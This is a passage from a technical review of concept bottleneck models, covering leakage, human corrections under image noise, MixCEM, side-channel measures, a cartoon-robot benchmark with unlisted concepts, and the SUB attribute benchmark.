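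| IntCEM | 8.0% | 96.1% | 78.0% | 96.8% | 42.1% |
| MixCEM | 11.6% | 96.6% | 90.4% | 98.5% | 83.7% |
| True concepts only | 0.5% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 76.4% | 76.4% |

All of these figures are for the shortened lists. With every one of the 22 bird concepts set to its true value, the CEM still got more than half of the noisy birds wrong, although it got 92% right when the same corrections went with clean images. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. It happens in the following steps:

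1. During training, the vectors for "hooked bill" come to carry other useful information, such as wing colour, and the label predictor learns to rely on it.
2. At test time, noise changes the pixels, and the network computes vectors unlike any that the label predictor met in training.
3. An expert sees the hooked bill and sets its probability to 1. By the mixing formula, the model now uses exactly the "present" vector, cᵢ⁺(x).
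4. That vector still comes from the noisy image. The label predictor gets the right choice of vector with corrupted contents, and its output is unreliable however many concepts the expert corrects.

A residual channel fails in the same way but more directly, because a correction to the named concepts doesn't touch it at all.

Image noise does not affect a plain CBM once all its concepts are corrected, because each correction replaces a concept value with a constant. After an expert has set all 22 values to 0 or 1, the label predictor receives the same input whether the photograph was clean or noisy, so the plain CBM's clean and noisy figures in the table are identical. The probabilistic CBM's figures are also identical, because its corrections insert fixed vectors.

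On clean AwA2 images with most concepts removed, correcting all nine remaining concepts lowered the plain CBM's accuracy from 76.3% to 69.6%. As with the digits, this is probably because the model's soft concept values had carried extra information that the corrections erased.

The results with complete concept lists show that the bypass itself causes the harm. On AwA2, with all 85 concepts present and correct, a plain CBM classified 99.5% of the noisy images correctly and a CEM classified 44.8% correctly. The CEM had come to depend on what its vectors carried, even though no concept was missing. A bypass doesn't always do this much harm, since the CEM recovered to 96.1% on CUB with all 112 concepts corrected.

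### A minimum standard for corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a standard, bounded intervenability, for what corrections should achieve. Suppose an expert supplies the true values c_S for some set S of concepts. The model should then do at least as well as the best possible predictor that knows only those values and never sees the image:

E_test[ q(y | x, c_S) ] ≥ E_data[ P(y | c_S) ]

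The left side is the average probability q that the model gives to the correct label y after the corrections, on whatever test data it is given. The right side is the same average for the ideal predictor on the real data distribution. The condition must hold for every set S, and is meant to ensure that an image, however badly damaged, never makes the model worse than having no image.

The researchers estimated the right-hand side with the classifier trained on true concepts, randomly hiding some of its inputs during training so that it could handle partial lists of concepts. On the noisy, incomplete CUB images, the CEM's accuracy fell below this estimate once an expert had corrected 40% of the concept groups. At 60%, its accuracy was 29.7%, compared with an estimated 55.5% from the concepts alone. The plain CBM also ended up below the estimate, at 79.6% against 87.6%, so a model can avoid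 leakage poisoning and still fail to meet the standard.

Bounded intervenability is in tension with another standard from the same paper, completeness-agnosticism, which requires that a model's accuracy hardly depend on which concepts are on its list. To meet that second standard, the model must let information pass from the image to the label outside the named concepts, even after a correction, or corrections would lower its accuracy. Bounded intervenability requires that corrections return the label predictor's input to something familiar even when the image is strange. A permanently open bypass around the concepts provides completeness-agnosticism but endangers bounded intervenability, and having no bypass does the reverse.

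Bounded intervenability is also limited because it assumes that the relationship between the concepts and the label hasn't changed. Noise doesn't affect that relationship, but a change like the one at the third clinic in the melanoma example reverses it, and then even true concept values lead to the wrong label.

### MixCEM: a bypass that closes under uncertainty

The proposed compromise is a bypass that is open for familiar images and closes for strange ones. MixCEM, short for Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model, builds each concept vector from two parts:

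cᵢ(x) = c̄ᵢ + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ)) rᵢ(x)

The first part, c̄ᵢ, is a global embedding. The model learns one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and uses the same two for every image. The second part, rᵢ(x), is a residual computed from the image, which carries whatever the concept's name doesn't cover. The model multiplies the residual by one minus the entropy of the concept prediction. Entropy, measured in bits, is 1 when the predicted probability is 0.5 and 0 when the probability is 0 or 1. A concept with a probability of 0.99 therefore keeps 92% of its residual, one with 0.9 keeps 53%, and one with 0.5 keeps none. The design relies on the finding from the noise experiments that concept predictions became much less certain on corrupted images.

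The global embeddings have to be useful on their own, since only they remain when the gate closes. The loss therefore includes label error, concept error, and a third term, which is the label error the model would make using only the true concepts and the global embeddings. Training also sets residuals to zero at random, a method called residual dropout, so that the label predictor learns to predict labels without them. At test time the model makes 50 predictions with different residuals dropped and averages them. After training, the researchers use held-out data to rescale the concept probabilities so that they reflect the model's real error rate, because an overconfident detector would keep the gate open.

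When an expert corrects a concept, the model switches fully to the "present" or "absent" vector. If the gate is closed, this amounts to inserting a constant, as in a plain CBM. If it is open, the useful extra information stays.

With all concepts corrected, MixCEM correctly classified 90.4% of the noisy, incomplete CUB images, compared with 44.6% for the CEM. On incomplete AwA2, the gap was 48 points. MixCEM also stayed above the minimum standard at every stage of correction on the incomplete birds. However, much of the 90.4% comes from the expert's corrections. The 22 true concepts alone give 87.6% accuracy on the birds, so the information MixCEM takes from the noisy photograph adds about three points there and about seven on the animals.

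Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found similar advantages for blurred, shrunken, rotated and rescaled images. They also trained models to judge whether eleven handwritten digits add up to more than a quarter of the maximum possible sum, with the identities of only five digits as concepts. They then tested the models on photographed house numbers. With all five concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points higher than the CEM's and 7 points higher than IntCEM's.

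On incomplete CUB, the amount of dropout made little difference, except that dropping every residual during training lowered accuracy. Reducing the weight on the third loss term made corrections less effective on both clean and noisy images. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training the label predictor to work with global embeddings and true concepts, and not just from the gate. Rescaling the probabilities helped on noisy images, particularly with the incomplete lists, so there is some evidence that the gate matters too.

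MixCEM was weak on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, it fell below the minimum standard at every nonzero level of correction the paper tabulates. With 40% of concepts corrected, it got 67.6%, compared with 81.9% for the true concepts alone. On CelebA, it was below the standard at 40%, 60% and 80%. The paper attributes this to unreliable concept labels, which no model learns well. The labels came from CLIP for CIFAR-10 and from subjective human judgements (such as attractiveness, presumably) for CelebA. The paper describes MixCEM's average accuracy over the whole course of correction as the highest on all tasks. This contradicts its own tables, where the plain CBM averaged 71.3% on noisy CIFAR-10 and MixCEM averaged 68.5%.

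Two other limits apply more widely. If the image is so bad that the expert can't recognise a concept either, nobody can correct that concept, and some of the corrupted residual may still get through. Even with all concepts corrected, MixCEM doesn't always return to its accuracy on clean images. On incomplete AwA2, it got 98.5% with clean images but 83.7% with noisy ones.

### Changed backgrounds and a gate that stays open

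Noise degrades the whole image, whereas TravelingBirds, a dataset Koh and colleagues used for testing, keeps the bird and replaces its background. Yellow-headed blackbirds, for example, are pasted onto aircraft carriers in the training images and saunas in the test images. A bypass that has learned to recognise aircraft carriers then makes the model's test predictions worse.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran this test with the full list and with the 22 concepts. With the short list, MixCEM outperformed the other models on the changed backgrounds, with or without corrections, and it beat IntCEM by more than ten points when all concepts were correct. But with the full list and no corrections, the plain, probabilistic and hybrid CBMs all outperformed MixCEM. The researchers suggest that fixed concept representations keep background information from reaching the label predictor. This explanation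 fits the plain and probabilistic models but not the hybrid one, which has a residual channel.

The gate's formula suggests a problem close to the one in TravelingBirds, though this is an inference and not a result from the paper. The gate depends only on how certain the named concept predictions are. Suppose a bird's bill, head, breast and tail are all plainly visible and typical of the species, but oil has stained its wings black, and wing colour isn't on the list. Every named detector can be both confident and correct, so the gates stay almost fully open and the misleading wing colour passes through the residuals. An expert reviewing the concepts would find nothing to correct. Entropy is a reasonable warning sign when the same disturbance affects both named and unnamed factors, as noise does, but it may not rise when only the unnamed factor has changed.

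MixCEM's results on TravelingBirds with the short list are mildly reassuring, since the birds were untouched. But the new scenery may also have made the concept detectors less certain, which would have closed the gates for a different reason. The digit task could settle this by replacing the six unlisted digits with house numbers, leaving the five named ones as they were in training, and checking both the certainty of the named concepts and the accuracy.

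### The case for keeping the leak

In the 2026 defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga argues for controlling leakage, though many researchers would take results like these as a reason to remove it altogether. The argument is that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, people put accuracy first, and a model can't be accurate without access to the missing information. The remaining question is what kind of leakage does no harm.

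The proposed answer, benign leakage, assumes that the representation of each concept, Ĉᵢ, divides into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a residual Rᵢ that it leaves alone. It has two conditions:

- *Sufficiency*: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). Once the true concepts are known, the residuals contain everything else that the image could reveal about the label.
- *Localization*: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ). What the correctable part adds to the rest of the representation matches what the true concept adds to the other true concepts. (The subscript −i means "all concepts except i".)

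If the residual also contained a copy of "hooked bill", the correctable part would add almost nothing, and an expert's correction would conflict with the copy. Localization rules this out. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that corrections may still fail when both conditions hold, because the label predictor may not use the correctable part.

The training method adds one term to the usual loss, the label error that remains when every concept has its true value:

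L_int = E[ −log P(y | g(x | C := c)) ]

Here g(x | C := c) is the full representation, including residuals, after all the concepts have been corrected. A short proof connects the loss to sufficiency. With a flexible enough label predictor, the lowest value the loss can reach is H(Y|C,R), the uncertainty about the label that remains when the concepts and residuals are known. This equals H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C). The first term depends only on the data, so training can lower this minimum only by increasing I(Y;R|C), the quantity that sufficiency concerns.

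The proof assumes localization. Espinosa Zarlenga bases this assumption on the hypothesis that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the corrected values where they are is simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere. In an experiment that supports this hypothesis, an otherwise ordinary network was trained without concept labels for its predictions but with simulated corrections to 22 arbitrary units. It learned to respond to corrections, and the units predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

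The main test used the 22 bird concepts and a hybrid CBM with 500 unlabelled values. Corrections barely helped such a model without the extra loss, but with it, accuracy rose steadily as simulated experts corrected more concepts. Before any corrections, the model classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM that detected concepts about equally well. The independent CBM was chosen as the baseline because it leaks very little. A jointly trained plain CBM, which is more usual, reached 56.5% with the same concepts in the 2025 experiments, so the gap would be smaller against that model, but still large.

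Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, nearly as many as for two CBMs trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0. So the hybrid model gives the named concepts similar priority, but comparing the top weights gives little information about the combined effect of 500 small weights on unnamed values.

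### What a user can no longer check

The usual objection is that if part of the decision depends on unnamed values, a person who reads the concepts can't reconstruct how the model reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete concept list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions, and that a partial explanation is still useful.

The reply seems to confuse explaining the model's prediction with explaining the bird's species. In a strict model with a short list of concepts, the named values fully explain why the model predicted a particular species, because the prediction used nothing else, but they can't explain why the bird is that species, because the deciding feature has no name. Someone auditing a decision mostly needs the explanation of the prediction, and a bypass takes that away. Whether 26 points of accuracy justify the loss depends on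 the use. They probably do for a bird-watching app, but a clinic may use concepts so that a doctor can see everything that went into the diagnosis.

Critics also worry that leakage makes corrections unpredictable. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes erratic behaviour under interventions to leakage, which it measures as a model's accuracy above a ceiling set by the best possible predictor given the true concepts. It makes an exception for side channels, which can legitimately exceed that ceiling. A model above the ceiling must have extra information, but a model below it may have some too. The CEM's 90.1% on incomplete AwA2 is nearly 14 points above the ceiling. Its 74.4% on incomplete CUB is below the ceiling of 87.6%, so the measure would be zero there, even though the CEM gained 18 points over a plain CBM.

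A bypass can also learn shortcuts, accidental regularities such as a background that often appears with a species, and use them to predict the label. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the concern legitimate and does not try to rebut it, on the grounds that all neural networks have this problem. That is true, but a bottleneck can reduce the problem, as it did in the original test with changed backgrounds, and a wide bypass may lose that advantage.

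The experiments in the defence of leakage also used test images from the same source as the training images. Sufficiency and localization concern a single distribution, and the extra loss trains the residuals only on familiar images. A hybrid CBM trained with this loss may respond well to corrections on clean photographs but still fail on noisy ones, where the hybrid CBM trained without it got 24.3%. The extra loss resembles the third term in MixCEM's loss, but MixCEM's term leaves out the residuals, which prepares the label predictor to work without them.

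### Measuring how much a model uses its side channel

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how often a side channel that bypasses the concepts changes a model's prediction. They run the model normally, then again with the side channel replaced by a value that doesn't depend on the image, such as its average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree, so a score of 100% means that the side channel never changed the prediction.

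This differs from the completeness score of Havasi and colleagues, which measures what information the side channel contains beyond the concepts. If the side channel contained only a copy of the concepts, the completeness score would be perfect even if every decision ran through the copy and the named values had no influence. Responding well to corrections doesn't prove low reliance on the side channel either, because, as Debot and Marra point out, a model can use its concepts heavily and still have a lot of decisive information in the side channel.

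They tested five kinds of model on CelebA, where the labels were whether a face is male, young or attractive, and on adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even in the digit task with flexible label predictors, where the named concepts (the identity of each digit) determine the sum and a side channel is unnecessary. Models tend to use a side channel when one is available, whether or not a concept is unnamed.

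Debot and Marra then added a penalty for disagreement between the two runs. In the digit task, the flexible models kept their high accuracy and stopped relying on the side channel. On CelebA, developers could use the penalty to choose how much accuracy to give up, and some models lost little. The most accurate model with a linear label predictor got 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it, and its largest weights moved from unnamed values to concepts such as grey hair. Models trained with the penalty also responded better to corrections.

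Linear predictors did badly on digit addition when they couldn't use the side channel, even though the concept list was complete. To see why, suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two can express that rule, but a side channel can supply the missing combinations, such as "the first without the second". A low score can therefore mean that the label predictor is too simple, in which case adding concepts wouldn't address the cause.

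The score is an estimate from test data. With 1,000 test images, a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts it within about four points of the true value with 95% confidence, provided future images come from the same distribution. Noise or a new camera would break that condition. A side channel that rarely matters on clean images could matter a lot once its values become extreme, so a high score on clean images can't rule out leakage poisoning.

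### Letting corrections reach the residual

In all the designs so far, a correction leaves the residual itself as it was. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, let it change. Their model treats the named concepts and the unnamed residuals as jointly random, with a multivariate normal distribution over their logits. For each image it predicts an average for every value and a covariance matrix, which describes how the values vary together. When an expert sets the concept logits to z_c, the expected residuals move from μ_r to

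μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

where μ_c is the concepts' predicted average, Σ_cc their covariance with each other and Σ_rc their covariance with the residuals. With one concept and one residual, both with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, a correction that raises the concept's logit by 3 raises the expected residual by 1.5. If an unnamed value tends to go with hooked bills, correcting "hooked bill" now adjusts it too. The model then converts all values to 0 or 1 before predicting the label, so small differences in probability can't carry hidden information.

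With the 22 bird concepts and 20 residuals, the model got 68.2% right before any corrections, against 64.8% for a CEM and 47.9% for a CBM with hard values. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of the 2025 experiments, where the CEM got 74.4% on birds. With the nine animal concepts, the model got 91.8%, about the same as the CEM's 91.9% and far above the hard CBM's 68.2%. When simulated experts corrected every bird concept, its accuracy rose above 90%, approaching the CEM's. With only a few corrections, it was more accurate than the CEM, which is useful because experts' time is expensive. It did less well on the complete AwA2 list, where it stayed below a linear classifier given the true concepts even after all 85 were corrected.

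Marcou and colleagues also trained with the loss from the defence of leakage. With this loss, models with 20 and 500 residuals responded about equally well to concept corrections, but without it, corrections left accuracy almost unchanged at 500 residuals. This comparison shows that the loss helps, but not how much the new link between concepts and residuals contributes. The researchers warn that the learned covariance may be weak, in which case a correction hardly changes the residuals.

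The main results are for ordinary test images. In principle, the link between concepts and residuals could help on noisy ones, since correcting the concepts would move the residuals towards values that usually accompany the corrected concepts. But the model computes both the averages and the covariances from the same image, so noise could corrupt the link as well as the residuals.

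## Robots with unlisted foot types: a test in which the missing concept is known

When researchers delete concepts from a bird dataset, they can measure the drop in accuracy, but it is hard to say which errors the deletion caused because nobody has the full rule that links a bird's features to its species. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on concept models published since 2020 and found that 72 used the CUB bird photographs, whose concept labels contain errors and gaps. They instead invented a task of sorting cartoon robots into two types, Glorps and Drents, by a rule they wrote. They therefore know which concept is missing, which robots it affects and how each robot got its label.

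In a psychology experiment reported in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo (2010) showed people eight robots of two types, Glorps and Drents, each with a different foot shape. All the Glorps had pointed feet and all the Drents had flat ones, but participants had to notice this for themselves. Of the 75 people who had to explain why each robot belonged to its type, 26 later stated the rule. Of the 75 who had to describe each robot, only 6 did. The describers mentioned feet more often than the explainers, but usually as particular shapes, such as triangles or squares. A concept list compiled from their descriptions could be accurate and still lack the distinction between pointed and flat feet.

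### The rule and the two lists

Skirzyński and colleagues gave each robot a score:

score = 6 × (how many of five features it has) + 8 if its feet are pointed − 3 if it has knees − 2 if it has elbows − 16.5

The five features are a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears. Robots with positive scores are nearly always Glorps, and those with negative scores are nearly always Drents. Chance noticeably affects only the 8% of robots with scores of 0.5 or −0.5, which get the unexpected label 11% of the time.

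There are five kinds of pointed foot and five kinds of flat foot. The training images contain three of each. The researchers compared two concept lists:

- The *oracle* list has seven concepts, one of which is whether the feet are pointed or flat.
- The *discovered* list has twelve. It replaces the single foot concept with six narrower ones, one for each kind of foot in the training images, as annotators might do if they listed what they saw.

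All ten kinds of foot are equally common in the test images, so 40% of the test robots have feet that the discovered list doesn't name.

A robot with flat, L-shaped feet has none of the listed foot types, such as five-sided flat feet or four-sided pointed feet, so the correct value of all six foot concepts is "false". The same is true of a robot with three-sided pointed feet. Suppose the two robots are otherwise identical, with two of the five features and no knees or elbows. The flat-footed robot scores −4.5 and is almost certainly a Drent, while the other scores 3.5 and is almost certainly a Glorp. A CBM with hard values gets the same input for both, so it has to give them the same label. An expert who can see the feet can't fix this by correcting the concept values, because they are already correct.

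### What full correction achieves

With the discovered list and every concept corrected, the CBM labelled 77% of the robots with unlisted feet correctly, and 92% of the others. With the oracle list, it got 91% and 93%. An ordinary black-box network labelled 88% of all the test robots correctly. Over the same robots, the CBM with corrections was about four points more accurate than the network when it used the oracle list, and about two points less accurate when it used the discovered one.

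Under the rule, someone who can't tell whether a robot's feet are pointed does best by answering "Glorp" if the robot has at least three of the five features. Working through the combinations shows that this is right for about 77% of robots, which matches the CBM's accuracy on unlisted feet. The CBM therefore did about as well as the missing information allowed, and a better label predictor wouldn't have helped.

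By the same calculation, the ceiling for the oracle list is about 93%, although someone who knew every feature would get 99%. The difference comes from elbows, which affect the label but appear on neither list. So even the "oracle" list leaves a factor unnamed, though omitting elbows lowers the ceiling much less than omitting the foot types does.

Without the foot concept, knowing whether a robot has knees is also less useful. The detector can only guess about knees, because the images are only 32 by 32 pixels. With the oracle list, correcting at most one concept per robot, most often knees, raised the CBM's accuracy from 84.5% to 91.8%. But if the feet are unknown, the best prediction depends only on the count of the five features, and learning about the knees can't improve it.

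A developer can lose the benefit of a concept without deleting it. Skirzyński and colleagues imagined someone who requires that knees never count against a robot being a Glorp, a plausible mistake because both types can have knees. The true weight is negative, so this constraint set the learned weight to zero. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and before any corrections the constrained model was more accurate than the unconstrained one because it ignored the knee detector, which was no better than chance. But correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight for the unconstrained model. Someone who compared the models only before corrections would have chosen the one that is worse for an expert to use.

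The discovered list could help flag robots with unlisted feet, though the researchers didn't test this safeguard. Every training robot has exactly one listed kind of foot, so a robot whose six foot entries are all "false" has a combination that never occurs in training. Software could check for that combination and send those robots to a person. The check might fail before the entries are corrected, if the detectors mistake a new foot for a familiar one. It also depends on the foot concepts being mutually exclusive and covering every training robot. A skin lesion with an unlisted colour might not produce a combination that is absent from training.

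### Three models that also use the image

Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the test with three models that can pass image information to the label predictor outside the named concept values. Two of the designs, the concept embedding model (CEM) and the probabilistic CBM, were also used in the bird and animal experiments. The third, the energy-based CBM, comes from *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) and uses one network to score how well an image, a set of concept values and a label fit together.

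| Model | Oracle list, no corrections | Oracle list, all corrected | Discovered list, no corrections | Discovered list, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| CEM | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Probabilistic CBM | 86.8% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based CBM | 87.3% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 84.3% |

"All corrected" means that the researchers supplied the true value of every concept for each robot where a correction seemed reasonably likely to change the label. With the discovered list, none of the models outperformed the black-box network, though the reasons differed between models.

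The CEM's vectors contained the missing information. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal values as input, to tell pointed from flat feet using the six foot vectors. When they trained and tested it on robots with unlisted feet, it was right at least 99% of the time. When they trained it on listed feet and tested it on unlisted ones, its accuracy in four runs was 90%, 58%, 48% and 30%. Like this second probe, the label predictor learned only from listed feet and then had to classify robots with unlisted ones.

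The CEM's own accuracy fits this account. In the run where the probe transferred well, the CEM labelled 83% of the robots with unlisted feet correctly before any corrections. In the other three runs it labelled 71% to 74% correctly, fewer than it would have by ignoring the feet and counting the five features. Four runs are few, but they show why it isn't enough to establish that a bypass carries the missing information, as Espinosa Zarlenga's sufficiency condition does for the residuals. A label predictor may be unable to use that information on new data.

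With the discovered list, correcting up to three concepts per robot lowered the probabilistic CBM's accuracy from 86.1% to 83.3%. The problem lies in how the model applies corrections. Each one replaces information from the image with a fixed vector for "present" or "absent", which protected the model from image noise in the bird experiments. But training fits these vectors to agree with the concept detector, and for a concept that the detector can't recognise, such as knees, the two vectors end up nearly identical. Correcting that concept removes the image information and adds almost no information about whether the concept is present.

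This can also happen when no relevant concept is unnamed. In a second version of the task, only the mouth, feet and knees affect the label, and 87.5% of robots are Glorps. Even with the oracle list, the probabilistic CBM called every robot a Glorp. Correcting up to three concepts left its accuracy at about 87%, so it would have given an expert almost no help in identifying the rare Drents. The same number of corrections raised the plain CBM's accuracy from 83.9% to 96.6%.

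The energy-based CBM did badly even before corrections, when it predicts the label from the image. It uses the same encoding of the image to predict the label and to detect concepts. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained it without the concept terms in its loss, accuracy rose by about eight points for both listed and unlisted feet. They conclude that learning the incomplete concepts made the encoding less informative about the label. They did this retraining only with the discovered list, so it can't separate the effect of an incomplete list from the effect of learning concepts at all. But the model reached 87.3% with the oracle list, which suggests that the choice of concepts largely explains the poor accuracy.

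The energy-based model also had almost no measured task leakage, 0.0017 compared with 0.052 for the plain CBM. The score measures leakage only in the concept values, which this model doesn't use for uncorrected predictions, so a model can score very well on leakage while bypassing its concepts entirely.

### When a language model writes the list

The researchers also tried three automated ways to choose or label concepts. In the first, CLIP labelled the discovered list. In the second, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the concepts. In the third, CLIP chose the concepts by ranking single words. For these lists, the plain CBM was a "label-free" version that uses CLIP's similarity scores as its concept values.

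When the researchers supplied the true value of every concept, this model's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% with CLIP's labels, from 72.7% to 64.1% with the language model's concepts, and from 74.2% to 68.4% with the single words. The probabilistic and energy-based models also lost accuracy. The CEM's accuracy changed very little, mainly because its predictions needed correcting for only about 5% of robots.

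A correction supplies an answer and also replaces the detector's output with a standard value. In the label-free CBM, for example, "present" becomes the 95th percentile of the training scores and "absent" becomes the 5th. To separate the two effects, Skirzyński and colleagues ran a control in which they "corrected" each model with its own answers. If a detector gave a concept a probability of 0.7, they supplied "present". No answer changed, so any effect on accuracy had to come from replacing the output with the standard value. The table gives the change in accuracy on the robots they corrected, averaged over correction limits of one, three and all concepts.

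| Concept list | CBM, own answers | CBM, true values | CEM, own answers | CEM, true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.0 | +25.4 | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Discovered | 0.0 | +27.7 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Discovered, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| Words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.3 | −4.1 |

With the last two lists, the label-free CBM lost exactly as much accuracy when given its own answers as when given the true ones, so it made no difference whether the answers were true. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the models rely on leakage, which any replacement destroys. Leakage probably explains most of the loss, but the percentile scores may also contribute, because they turn a mild judgement into an extreme one. The CEM's results for the first two lists show that a replacement can destroy useful information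 even when corrections help overall, in which case the true values more than make up for the loss.

Corrections did not improve the label-free model's accuracy on real images either. In Derm7pt, a skin lesion dataset with seven concepts, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% for a CBM trained on clinicians' labels. The label-free model's accuracy went from 69.7% to 68.8%, with a low of 60.0% after two corrections. On 25 bird species, the model trained on human labels rose from 39.6% to 70.6% and the label-free model fell from 84.8% to 44.5%, though these figures come from a single run.

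Automating the corrections showed that average accuracy can be a poor guide to how useful a corrector will be. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and now dated language model, answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly from sharper images, the same as a simulated expert. With the oracle and discovered lists, the expert's answers gave the CBM 42% of the improvement available from perfect corrections, but the language model's gave it only 11%. The expert was 80% accurate on every concept, while the language model's answers about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, were no better than guesses. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers about knees, the results reversed.

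### A named attribute on an unusual bird

Because the robots' foot types are not in the vocabulary, an expert has no foot-type concept to correct. Another kind of novelty is a named attribute that appears where it never did in the training data. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) built *SUB*, a benchmark of 38,400 synthetic bird images, to test this. Each image shows one of 33 species with a single attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

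Image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay in response to such a request. The researchers therefore had the generator produce two images in parallel, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that it could more easily draw with a yellow crown. Both started from the same random noise. At each step, the method averaged the two predictions of what noise to remove wherever they were similar, and it gradually let the images separate. A second model checked the results, and the researchers kept the best 50 of 500 images for each combination. After human checks removed unreliable attributes and combinations, people judged 98.9% of the tested attribute labels to be correct.

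The benchmark measures how often a model detects the new attribute and how often it correctly leaves out the old one. The last column below gives accuracy on the same attributes in ordinary CUB photographs.

| Model | Detects the new attribute | Leaves out the old attribute | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent training | 40.8% | 51.6% | 95.9% |
| CBM, joint training | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.1% |
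| CBM, separate detector per concept | 0.4% | 100.0% | 78.3% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 87.2% | 77.9% |
| CBM, independent, labels for each image | 32.8% | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 79.4% |

Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than chance, which they put at 50%. That comparison can mislead, because most attributes are absent from most birds and a cautious detector will usually predict "absent". The model with separate detectors scored 0.4% and 100% by predicting "absent" almost every time. Comparing the two attributes in the same images is more informative. The independently trained CBM reported the old attribute, which was no longer there, in 48.4% of cases and the new one in only 40.8%. The CEM reported the old one in 12.8% and the new one in 45.7%, so its predictions did reflect the change in the image to some extent.

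The researchers think the models recognise the species and then reproduce its usual attributes. Training on labels for each image, instead of one set per species, didn't solve the problem. But those labels are noisy, and a blue jay's crown is still blue in nearly all the photographs, so the training data did little to separate the attribute from the species. CLIP and similar models, which had much broader training, picked the new attribute from a list of alternatives 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

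A year later, *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six concept models on the same images. The models detected the new attribute in 28% to 34% of cases and left out the old one in 50% to 61%, so newer designs hadn't fixed the problem.

A person can correct these mistakes, since "yellow crown" is on the list. The label predictor then receives a combination of concepts that no training species had, and SUB doesn't test how it responds. Better detectors could solve the problem in SUB, but the failure with the robots remains even when the detectors are perfect, because the vocabulary lacks a concept it needs.

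### From cartoon robots to real tasks

Skirzyński and colleagues expect a finding to apply to a real task when the same mechanism is present there, but warn that their accuracy figures may be too optimistic for real data. The mechanism in the main result is that two inputs have the same concept values but different labels, which can happen with photographs as well as cartoons.

The size of the effect depends on the researchers' choices. If only 10% of the test robots had unlisted feet, accuracies of 77% on those robots and 92% on the rest would average 90.5%, above the black-box network's 88%, although that network would probably improve too. The network was also small and learned from only 3,800 robots. A network with broader training might cope better with new feet, or worse if it relied on other shortcuts. The benchmark can't show how often real lists fail in this way, because the researchers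 chose what to leave out.

Alshami and colleagues report a similar case with real photographs from PartImageNet, which has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all naming parts of objects. A classifier that receives the true concept values reaches only about 12% accuracy. Three CBMs with hard values got 9% to 10% even though, as with the robots, their concept predictions were nearly perfect (98% accurate). Three models with soft values or embeddings got 71% to 75%, close to an ordinary network's 77%. Models of this kind, which use image information beyond the concepts, did far better here than on the unlisted feet, probably because the test photographs resembled the training ones, so the label predictor could use what it had learned.

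The robots benchmark also simulates its experts, who correct the concepts most likely to change the prediction. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports studies in which experts and laypeople chose their own corrections, making two or three on average. Their corrections often made the concept values more accurate but mostly did not improve task accuracy. The main exception was an inaccurate model used by laypeople, whose corrections left its accuracy unchanged or raised it.

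## Finding the missing concept: language models, residual training and adaptation to new data

Skirzyński and colleagues knew which concept their robot classifier lacked because they had left it out themselves. Developers of a real system usually have only symptoms, such as falling accuracy at a new hospital, and must work out both what is missing and what to call it. These tasks are separate because a search can find a pattern in a network's internal values that improves predictions without producing a word for it. Even a word that fits the pattern may describe something that is only correlated with the cause.

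Much of this work starts from *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which defines a completeness score as the share of a trained network's above-chance accuracy that a predictor can recover from the concept scores alone. On a two-class task, where chance accuracy is 50%, a network with 90% accuracy and concepts that support 80% would have a score of 30/40, or 0.75. The method then learns concepts that raise this score, without human labels. Each concept is a vector in the space of the network's internal values, and the method does not name it. Because the score is relative to the network's own accuracy, a list without wing colour can still score 1 if the network does not use wing colour.

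### Searching a word list for the best fit

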